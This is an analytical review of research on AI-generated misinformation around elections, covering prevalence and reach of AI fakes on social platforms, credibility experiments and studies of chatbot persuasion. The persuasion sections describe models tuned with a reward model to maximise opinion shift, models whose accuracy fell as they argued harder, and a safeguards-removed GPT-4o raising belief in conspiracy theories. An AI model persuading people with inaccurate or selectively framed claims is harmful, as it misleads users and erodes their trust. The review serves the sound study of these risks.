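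But the sceptics could still be right even though AI's share of misinformation is growing. Before the 2025 midterm elections in the Philippines, Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reported that AI fakes had become more frequent and more deceptive, but simpler manipulations were still more common. Some AI fakes also mislead people very little. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) identified 17 false claims with little or no potential to misinform, such as a viral image of Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president, in American detention. The image was fake, but the United States had detained him.

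Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" on the 2024 elections but leaves room for subtle ones. They argue that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters, there would probably be signs such as discrepancies in the polls. But the polls could match the result even if fakes had swayed many voters, because someone persuaded in September would give pollsters the new preference in October. Only a late shift would leave a gap, and polls often miss by a few points anyway. In *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their paper, they warn against either minimising or magnifying the risks on the basis of "a thin empirical record".

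Skeptics have a stronger case when they say that other sources of falsehood mattered more than AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories before the US vote, about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. Fact-checkers from five countries make a similar point in the Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt*, saying that domestic actors often produce the most viral and damaging campaigns. However, another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan animosity.

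### The questions in dispute

After the 2026 midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness were still open. The two sides disagree about how much false content people see, how far it spreads, whether people believe it, and what chatbots do with it.

AI's share of false content doesn't show whether people are seeing more false content overall. Suppose someone used to see 100 false posts a month, two of them AI-generated, and now sees 25 AI-generated ones. If the total is still 100, AI has merely replaced older methods. If the other 98 posts are still there, the total is 123 and exposure has grown. Sceptics can accept the first outcome, but the second would count against them if AI had caused the increase.

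| Question | Evidence against those who expect serious harm | Evidence against the sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much false content do people see? | AI's share rises, but total views of false content don't | AI causes total views of false content to rise |
| How far does it travel? | AI fakes stay among people who already consumed a lot of misinformation | AI fakes regularly reach people who saw little before, or outperform older kinds of fake |
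| Do people believe it? | People believe a claim no more often in an AI-generated version than in a version made without AI | People believe the AI-generated version clearly more often, and the difference lasts |
| What do chatbots do with it? | Chatbots reliably correct false claims that users ask about | Chatbots often confirm such claims, and users accept the answers |

The sceptics' argument about distribution is weakest when applied to chatbots' mistakes, because users go to the chatbot themselves. Simon and Altay compare these mistakes to those of friends and relatives, which people cope with every day. They also cite a 2025 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI to get news. But a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, while a friend's mistake usually reaches only a few people.

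## How much false content is AI-generated and how far it travels

In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like a small American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation and that its journalists did not exist. That September, its operators had stopped copying articles from other sites and started rewriting them with a language model. Outsiders can date the switch to the day, which allows a rare before-and-after comparison of how AI affects a propagandist's work.

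### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 paper by Morgan Wack and three colleagues, examines the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. (A separate study of influencers and consultants has the same short title.) Until 20 September, every article was copied almost word for word from a few sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, with the original outlet's name replaced. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. Some articles also contained stray notes from the model. One credited OpenAI's GPT-3, and others repeated the operators' instructions, such as to favour Republicans and sound cynical about NATO.

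After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues cautiously used the busier months before that as the baseline.

The model also let the operators use a wider range of sources. When they were copying articles, they needed ones that already had the right slant. With a model, they could add the slant to a Fox News report or translate Russian state media into English. Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered more subjects as a result. Their main measure is how many topics an average article mixed, which isn't quite the same as how many the site covered, but the new sources also suggest broader coverage.

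More output did not make the articles less persuasive. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, Wack and colleagues used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with their main claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

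Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed in September, for example that the operators hired more people. More importantly, most of the extra articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operation used that appearance to plant just over a dozen invented stories, including one that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including some members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media. Production more than doubled, but the article count doesn't show whether AI helped that story reach anyone, so the effect on the audience $V$ in the earlier formula is unknown.

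### False posts on six platforms

To measure what people see, researchers need a sample that reflects how often posts are viewed. Science Feedback and its partners built one in October 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Only LinkedIn supplied the random sample they requested, so they relied on searches for the other platforms.

1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the keywords were neutral ("migrants"). The rest were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of false claims ("climate scam").
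2. The searches returned about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. A language model filtered out irrelevant material such as sport and celebrity gossip.
3. The researchers drew 500 posts per platform and country, making each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000.
4. Fact-checkers sorted the relevant posts into false or misleading, credible, unverifiable (mostly opinion), borderline (feeding a misleading story without an outright falsehood) and abusive. For each false post, they also recorded whether it contained AI-generated images or video, and whether it carried an AI label.

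A second fact-checker independently rated a fifth of the posts and agreed with the first in 85% of cases.

| Platform | False posts (exposure-weighted prevalence) | AI-generated share of false posts | AI-generated false posts (product) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
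| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. For TikTok, about 6% of views in the sample (25% × 24%) went to AI-generated falsehoods. Multiplying the shares is valid only if both use the same weighting. The AI shares are plain counts of posts, but widely viewed posts were more likely to be sampled, so the counts already estimate shares of views. Weighting them by views again would count popularity twice.

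The denominator needs more care. Science Feedback calculated prevalence as false posts divided by false, credible and unverifiable posts, leaving out borderline and abusive ones. If $p$ is the published prevalence and $q$ is the share of all relevant posts that were false, borderline or abusive, then the share of all relevant posts that were false is

$$f = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-p}$$

On TikTok, $q$ was 43.2%, so $f$ is about 19%. This correction lowers AI-generated falsehoods from 6% to about 4.5% of all relevant posts in the sample. The same correction lowers YouTube's share from 2.3% to 1.9%.

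The sample covers only five topics and excludes content such as dance videos and football, so these percentages don't apply to all TikTok viewing. If a tenth of viewing concerned the five topics (an invented figure), AI-generated falsehoods about them would make up around half a percent of all viewing. The five topics are also contested, so false posts are presumably more common on them than on most others.

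The choice of keywords probably raises the figures further, because fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or suspicious term if its first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly re-drew the keyword list at random, using data from the project's first measurement in spring 2025, and found that keyword choice could add more uncertainty than ordinary sampling error. Science Feedback's published range for TikTok, 22.6% to 27.5%, doesn't include this source of error. The pooled figure also hides large differences between countries, since prevalence on TikTok was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

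The AI shares, however, are probably too low. Fact-checkers looked only for synthetic images and video but divided by all false posts, including text-only ones. This lowers the share most on X, where many posts are text, and least on TikTok and YouTube, where everything is video. Fact-checkers will also have missed some fakes convincing enough to pass as real.

Only 16.5% of the AI-generated false posts carried a visible AI label. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* and the full report it summarises break this down as 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook and 0.9% on YouTube, with no labelled posts elsewhere. These figures are almost certainly shares of the AI-generated false posts on all platforms together, because they add up to roughly 16.5%, and an overall labelling rate can't be higher than the highest platform's rate. TikTok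 therefore labelled more than 14% of its own AI-generated false posts, though still a minority.

Health was the subject of 57% of the AI-generated false posts on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. In one YouTube video, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat, claims that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label, and the channel, which features only this invented doctor, earned advertising money. The AI-generated false posts in the sample had about 34 million views in total. About 23 million of these (69%) were on TikTok, where they made up 4% of the sample's 604 million views. The AI-generated false posts on TikTok were therefore about as popular as the other posts in the sample, which had been selected for popularity.

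### Engagement with unreliable accounts

Science Feedback also compared accounts that had shared at least two false posts with accounts that almost always shared credible information. Relative to their follower counts, the unreliable accounts received about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares per post on YouTube, 10 times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. Science Feedback calls this ratio the "misinformation premium". It found no significant difference on LinkedIn.

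This evidence is about accounts, not AI. AI fakes were most common on TikTok and YouTube, yet the premium in interactions per follower for unreliable accounts was highest on YouTube and lower on TikTok than anywhere except LinkedIn. When the researchers compared TikTok accounts of similar size, the premium disappeared for all but the largest quarter. Unreliable accounts can also get more interactions per follower but fewer in total. On TikTok, the average unreliable account had 117,000 followers and 27 interactions per thousand followers, or about 3,200 interactions per post. The average credible account had 893,000 followers and 12.7 interactions per thousand, or about 11,300 per post. On YouTube, the same calculation gives about 3,500 for unreliable accounts and 1,100 for credible ones.

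The platforms' algorithms alone may not explain either result, because followers of a partisan account may react to its posts more eagerly than a news agency's followers do. Testing whether AI helps falsehoods spread requires comparing AI-generated falsehoods with other falsehoods.

### AI fakes and other fakes on X

X's Community Notes make that comparison possible. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. X publishes the notes, so researchers can use them as a large list of misleading posts with explanations of what is wrong.

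Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 91,452 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to classify whether each note described AI-generated content. This identified 4,577 posts, or 5.0% (the paper gives 5.06%).

They then compared how far these posts and the others spread, holding constant the type of media, the month, and the author's number of followers, accounts followed, account age and verification status. AI-generated posts received about 34% more likes (the regression coefficient was 0.294, and $e^{0.294} \approx 1.34$), 11% more reposts and 10% more views.

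The 10% difference in views is the relevant figure for exposure, and it is modest. As a rough measure of how viewers reacted, dividing the multipliers gives AI-generated posts about 22% more likes per view (1.34/1.10) but practically the same number of reposts per view.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs' paper has several weak points:

- The abstract states that AI fakes tend to come from smaller accounts. In the paper's own data, their authors had more followers on average: 950,660, against 585,671 for the others. The regression controls for followers, so the estimates of reach survive, but the claim that AI fakes go viral *despite* coming from small accounts doesn't.
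- Three research assistants checked 400 posts. On average they saw AI in 75% of the posts that the model had classed as AI-generated, but also in 22% of those it had classed as not. Their agreement with one another was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- A language model, and not a human reader, judged how believable the posts were. The paper concludes that AI fakes were slightly less believable, yet the model rated 45% of them highly believable, against 42% of the others.

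The 22% greatly affects the estimated AI share because the model classed 95% of the posts as not AI-generated. If the assistants were right, the true share would be 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.22, or about 25%. They may well have been wrong, given how often they disagreed, and they knew they were looking for AI. Still, the 5% estimate is much less certain than the 91,452 posts behind it suggest. Mislabelling would also put some AI fakes in the comparison group, which tends to make any real difference in reach look smaller.

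In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built CONVEX, a dataset of about 152,000 posts paired with Community Notes that mention an image or video. The notes run up to January 2026 and, unlike those used by Drolsbach and Pröllochs, include ones that never achieved a helpful rating. They sorted the media using keywords and a model that can read images. When they checked 600 pairs themselves, they agreed with the labels in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the category.

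| Kind of media | Share of flagged images | Share of flagged videos | Virality share, images | Virality share, videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Miscaptioned media dominate, as they did in the fact-checks that Dufour and colleagues examined. To compare reach, Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its total of reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% of flagged images or videos for the month. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category $c$:

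$$V(c) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{viral})}{P(c)}$$

A value of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among all flagged posts. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals $P(\text{viral} \mid c)/P(\text{viral})$. Since 1% of flagged images are viral by definition, a value of 1.56 means that a flagged AI-generated image had about a 1.6% chance of being viral. For a flagged AI-generated video, the chance was about 1.25%.

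AI-generated images therefore made up roughly a quarter of the viral images (16.3% × 1.56), while miscaptioned ones still made up more than half. Both figures are approximate because the published values are averages over months. The monthly counts are also small. If the 66,135 images were spread evenly over the period, only about 20 a month would count as viral, perhaps five of them AI-generated, so a single popular fake could visibly change a month's result. But AI-generated images were overrepresented among viral images in most months, which is unlikely to be pure chance.

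Chrysidis and colleagues also measured the kind of reaction that posts received. For each post they took the logarithms of its reposts, replies and likes, and expressed each as a distance $z$ from the month's average, in standard deviations. Their engagement index is

$$E = z_{\text{reposts}} + z_{\text{replies}} - 2z_{\text{likes}}$$

A high value means that people discussed or shared a post more than they liked it. Miscaptioned posts had higher values than AI-generated ones, which attracted mostly likes. This fits what Drolsbach and Pröllochs found, but it also limits what the virality result shows, because the definition of viral counts a like the same as a repost. A post can therefore count as viral without many people reposting it.

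The median AI-generated video got its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for the median miscaptioned video. Among videos with notes, raters reached consensus on 36% of the AI-generated ones and 30% of the miscaptioned ones. Consensus also took fewer notes for AI-generated videos (1.26 on average, compared with 1.41). Chrysidis and colleagues describe this as quicker consensus and "swift collective correction", but they measured how many notes consensus took, not how many hours.

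The pattern was different on Reddit. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) studied 5,660 image posts in five communities. Posts they classed as false but not AI-generated had an average score (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes) of about 35,600, compared with about 23,000 for posts classed as both. But chains of reposts containing both false and AI-generated content were by far the longest, averaging 27 posts, compared with fewer than three for false content alone. This difference may partly reflect how chains were labelled, because a longer chain has more chances to include a post that a classifier flags. One of the five communities was also devoted to deepfakes, and the classifier for false content agreed with human judges only about 80% of the time. The Reddit results are therefore much weaker evidence than those from X.

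### Different totals, different shares

Three of these research teams estimated how much of the false content on X is AI-generated, and their answers range from 4.4% to 16.3%.

| Study | What it counted on X | AI-generated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science Feedback | False posts on five topics in four European countries, October 2025, weighted by views | 4.4% |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | Posts with a helpful note, on any topic, January 2023 to January 2025 | 5.0% |
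| Chrysidis and colleagues | Notes about images, up to January 2026 | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Notes about videos, up to January 2026 | 12.8% |

These figures could all be right, because each is a share of a different total. Science Feedback included text-only false posts, which can only lower the share of synthetic images and video. Drolsbach and Pröllochs' study period ended before the best video generators came into use. Chrysidis and colleagues kept only notes that mention an image or video, which excluded most posts where the false claim is in the text, even those with a genuine photograph. They also counted notes instead of posts. AI-generated posts receive slightly fewer notes each, so AI's share of the flagged posts may be a percentage point or two higher than the table shows.

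The Science Feedback figure is also the least precise. Its X sample contained fewer than 200 false posts, so 4.4% represents fewer than ten AI-generated posts.

Subject matter differs just as much. Among the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs sampled on X, 30% were about entertainment and 2% about health. On TikTok, Science Feedback classed more than half as health misinformation. Science Feedback searched for health as one of its five topics and discarded entertainment, so its sample could not have had the same mix. Audiences on the two platforms may also have different tastes.

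In Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data, AI-generated posts received 8% more views on average than the other posts, before any controls. They made up 5.0% of the posts, so they accounted for about 5.4% of the views. On these figures, the difference in reach between AI fakes and other fakes has little effect on how much AI-generated content people see.

### What flagged posts leave out

Both comparisons of reach on X include only posts that somebody flagged, which can create a difference in reach where none exists. For example, 1,000 AI-generated and 1,000 miscaptioned posts could have the same reach, with 100 posts in each group getting 100,000 views and the other 900 getting 1,000, an average of 10,900. If volunteers flagged every popular post, but only half of the obscure miscaptioned posts and a tenth of the obscure AI-generated ones, which are harder to recognise, the flagged AI-generated posts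 would average about 53,100 views and the flagged miscaptioned posts 19,000.

| | Popular posts flagged | Obscure posts flagged | Average views of flagged posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | 100 | 90 | about 53,000 |
| Miscaptioned | 100 | 450 | 19,000 |

Anyone who studied only the flagged posts would conclude that AI nearly triples the reach of a falsehood, although it has no effect. The bias can also go the other way. If volunteers recognised AI images so easily that they flagged even those hardly anyone had seen, AI posts would look less popular than they are.

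It is uncertain whether the sample overstates or understates the reach of AI-generated posts. These posts wait longer for a first note, which suggests that volunteers find them harder to spot or care less about them. That would make the sample exaggerate their reach, but the delay may also increase their actual reach by giving them more time to spread unchallenged. Raters agree more easily on AI-generated videos, so a sample limited to helpful notes may include more obscure ones, which would understate their reach. Chrysidis and colleagues also had to leave out posts that were no longer accessible, and nobody knows whether those were disproportionately AI-generated. The 10% advantage in views is small enough that any of these biases could produce it or hide a larger one.

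The view-weighted sample avoids this problem because fact-checkers rated posts whether or not anyone had complained about them. But Science Feedback used it to estimate how common AI fakes are and did not test whether they spread further than other falsehoods.

### Addition or replacement

None of these shares can settle whether AI fakes add to the falsehoods people see or only replace older kinds.

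In the early evidence, AI-generated images seemed to be replacing other images more than adding to the total. Dufour and colleagues found that the surge in AI-generated images in 2023 did not raise the share of fact-checked claims that relied on any image. That share kept falling as video became more common. However, fact-checks are a poor guide to the total amount of false content in circulation. Fact-checkers can write only so many articles, so covering one claim often means leaving out another. They also chose AI images partly for their novelty, and in early 2023 several organisations were checking the same ones, such as the picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket.

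In CONVEX's monthly counts, AI-generated media seems more to have added to edited and miscaptioned media than to have replaced it. Notes about AI-generated media increased, while notes about edited media stayed fairly level and miscaptioned media remained the largest category. But Community Notes expanded over the period, and with more volunteers looking, the real number of edited images might have fallen even though the count stayed level.

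Science Feedback comes closest to showing how much AI has contributed to the growth of false content, because it measured prevalence twice. Between spring and October 2025, the false share on TikTok rose from about 20% to 25%. In October, 6 of those 25 percentage points were AI-generated, but how much of the increase came from AI is unknown because fact-checkers did not look for AI in the spring sample. If AI had accounted for 1 point in spring, its growth would explain the whole increase. If it had already accounted for 5 points, its growth would explain only 1 point of the increase, and other falsehoods would explain the remaining 4.

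If the two samples are comparable, AI-generated falsehoods account for only part of the rise in false content on YouTube. The false share rose from about 8.5% in spring to 12.3% in October, when AI-generated falsehoods made up 2.3% of the sample. Even if there had been none in spring, the share of other falsehoods must have grown by at least 1.5 percentage points. But it is doubtful that the samples are comparable. The researchers gained access to YouTube's and TikTok's data interfaces in time for the second measurement, so part of the increase on both platforms could come from the new way of collecting posts.

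A third measurement with the same method and the same AI check would show whether AI fakes and total falsehoods are rising together, but not whether AI caused the rise. Without AI, whoever invented Dr. Navarro might have hired an actor to play the doctor. A platform such as TikTok could test this by hiding AI-generated videos from a random group of users and counting the falsehoods they still see. If the false share of their viewing on these topics fell from 25% to about 20%, the AI fakes had been adding to the falsehoods people saw, whereas a share still near 25% would mean other falsehoods had replaced them.

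## Whether people find AI-generated falsehoods more credible

A parent who sees an AI-generated video of a nurse recommending tonic water for measles may believe the claim, recognise that the nurse is synthetic, send the video to a friend, or grow warier of vaccines. Experiments measure all four outcomes. A parent can recognise that the nurse is synthetic and still believe the claim, or think she is real and reject it, yet researchers sometimes treat a result about one outcome as evidence about another.

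In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether 973 American adults could tell AI-generated video from real footage. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On average they had predicted this score almost exactly, but they overrated themselves relative to other people, placing themselves at about the 63rd percentile of Americans when the average within a group is the 50th. Participants who were surer of their answers than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because some people tend to pick high numbers on survey scales. The clips also made no false claims, so mistaking a synthetic clip for a real one did not mean believing anything false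 about its subject.

### The same story with and without AI

Early experiments on text had conflicting results. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) found that people rated false tweets by GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, as more accurate than false tweets by humans. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite this experiment and one by Goldstein and colleagues (2024), *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, as evidence that AI writes falsehoods as persuasive as people's. But Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, cite an American experiment with false COVID-19 stories in which readers rated the AI-written ones as less accurate than the human-written ones, though they were about equally willing to share both.

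Stefkovics and Gere's own experiment is far larger, with about 26,400 people in 27 European countries. In May and June 2025, each participant read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Four came from human sources and four from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each set had two true and two false items. Nobody told participants which were which. They rated on four-point scales how real each item seemed and how likely they would be to share it.

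Respondents gave false items an average rating of 2.15 for how real they seemed, and true items 2.60. Whether AI or a human made the item mattered much less. After adjusting for respondents' characteristics, the AI version of a false story seemed 0.07 standard deviations more real than the human version, about a seventh of the gap between true and false human-made stories. The AI versions of true stories seemed 0.08 standard deviations more real, so AI did not help false stories more than true ones. Willingness to share differed by 0.02 standard deviations.

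The experiment's design could hide a larger effect. GPT-4o expanded on headlines from human-made items and generated a picture for each, so the experiment tested how well it presents existing falsehoods, not whether it can invent more credible ones. Local experts then translated the items from English, which may have removed some of the model's fluency. The experiment also used at most eight false stories, all about one war.

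Stefkovics and Gere never asked respondents who or what had made a news item, so they overstate their results when they conclude that respondents couldn't tell human-made from AI-generated news. Someone who was sure that a model had written an item might still have rated it as real.

Still, the result agrees with the survey on DC Weekly, whose AI-rewritten articles persuaded readers about as well as its copied ones. For short written items, the sceptics seem to be right that AI adds little credibility.

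### Confessions on video

Video might be different, because a recording seems to be evidence for a claim as well as a statement of it. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made two confession videos. In one, a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe, and in the other, a fictional vegan influencer admits to eating meat. They filmed each script with an actor, then made a deepfake version with face-swapping software for the official and an AI video generator for the influencer.

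Participants who had no warning found the deepfakes about as incriminating as the real recordings. They rated the official's guilt at an average of 2.14 after seeing the deepfake and 2.18 after seeing the recording, on a scale from −3 to +3. Among those who saw the deepfake of the influencer, 88% judged her guilty because of what she said on video, compared with 83% of those who saw the actor. These groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate difference.

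This is close to the comparison needed to assess the synthetic James Talarico advertisement, but any actor can play the invented official because nobody has seen him before. Voters who know Talarico's face would notice an actor, so a deepfake may be more convincing in his case. An experiment with invented people can't detect that advantage.

### Persuasion in conversation

Research on persuasion has moved from single messages to chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between them and a control group that had no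 such conversation.

Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions by roughly 10 points, 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which changed them by roughly 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the model's training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. In one method, they trained a copy of GPT-4o, called a "reward model", on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough for a propagandist to run privately, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

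| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points over a basic instruction | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points lower |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | 4.9 points higher |
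| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | 12.5 points lower |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher in open models, no clear pattern in the companies' own models |

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, even when the model had the participant's age, politics and stated reasons. This supports the sceptics' view that tailoring matters little. Telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than psychological techniques such as appealing to the listener's moral values.

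The amount of information seemed to matter most. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a partly different team, tested this explanation against human opponents. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and typing speed, it tied with debaters who had since practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time, and its arguments may be no better, word for word, than a good debater's.

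The advantage extended to behaviour in one test, where AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, again in text conversations. But asking for a donation to a real charity, or arguing for a policy, is different from convincing someone of a falsehood.

### Why persuasive models said more that was false

The accuracy figures in the table come from a check of 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

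Hackenburg and Tappin's team also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. It would also make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

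The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The more likely explanation is that a large number of specific claims makes a case sound well supported, and that a model pushed to produce more of them runs out of solid claims and starts to include doubtful ones. Listeners can't check 22 claims in a short conversation, so the doubtful ones also make the case seem stronger.

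The model's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points when it was instructed to argue with evidence, even though the instruction didn't change the facts it had learned. A model that knows the facts may therefore mislead people even when nobody has asked it for a falsehood. But the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training on persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive, though it didn't clearly make them more persuasive either.

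The participants in these experiments changed their opinions on policies, and a policy opinion can be reasonable even if some of the claims supporting it are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested belief in falsehoods more directly. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a chatbot argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

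| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Without the accuracy instruction, the chatbot was about equally good at spreading and correcting false beliefs. The instruction made it roughly two-thirds less effective at spreading them but hardly affected how well it corrected them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot argued against the theory, but it was also less persuasive when it argued for the theory as instructed. The remaining effect shows the limits of checking claims one at a time, because a model can still lead people to a false conclusion by picking true but suggestive facts and leaving out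 their context.

Costello and colleagues also found that a correction straight afterwards more than reversed the increase in belief. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, to below its starting level. The participants were unsure to begin with, which probably made them easier to move in both directions than committed believers or sceptics.

In the last experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it publicly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 23 and 21 points, but the proportion of people willing to post in favour rose by only about 9 points for each model, which was not statistically significant in either case. Across all the models, arguing against a theory lowered that proportion by 24 points. People may worry that posting something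 doubtful will hurt their reputations, so those a chatbot convinces in private won't necessarily support the theory in public.

### People and simulated readers

If falsehoods persuade through familiar tactics, people who know those tactics may be harder to fool. Guo and colleagues catalogued the tactics used in 214,646 fact-checked claims, such as appeals to authority and fear. They turned the results into a briefing, where they also reminded readers that a claim can use these tactics and still be true.

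In the human experiment, they assigned 749 American adults to this briefing, one of three shorter alternatives or no briefing. Each participant rated the believability of 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The main outcome was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. The full briefing increased this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the increase was not statistically significant. The increase was 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that participants called unfamiliar and close to zero on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same.

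The result for unfamiliar topics is promising but uncertain, because participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which may have changed what they thought they knew, and because fewer people finished the experiment in the groups that had to study the tactics (85%, against 92% in the others). The experiment also included no false claims written by humans, so it can't show whether AI-generated falsehoods are more credible than human ones. Even without a briefing, participants resisted the AI-generated falsehoods fairly well, with a 76% chance of rating a true claim above a false one.

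Guo and colleagues separately had GPT-4o-mini play American survey respondents. The full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points for these simulated readers, more than five times its effect on people. In a further test, which used only simulated readers, a model wrote more believable falsehoods when it had information about the tactics. The average believability of its falsehoods rose from 2.68 to 2.94, below the 3.13 for false or disputed claims that had actually circulated about the same events.

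No person gave any of the ratings in that last comparison, so it doesn't show that people find AI's falsehoods less credible than human ones. The fivefold difference in the briefing's effect shows how much simulated readers' reactions can differ from people's. The same doubt applies to Drolsbach and Pröllochs's believability ratings for posts on X, which came from a language model.

### The liar's dividend

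AI fakes might also make people doubt things that are true, which is the concern behind the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this effect in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, while others saw no response. One version of the statement stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

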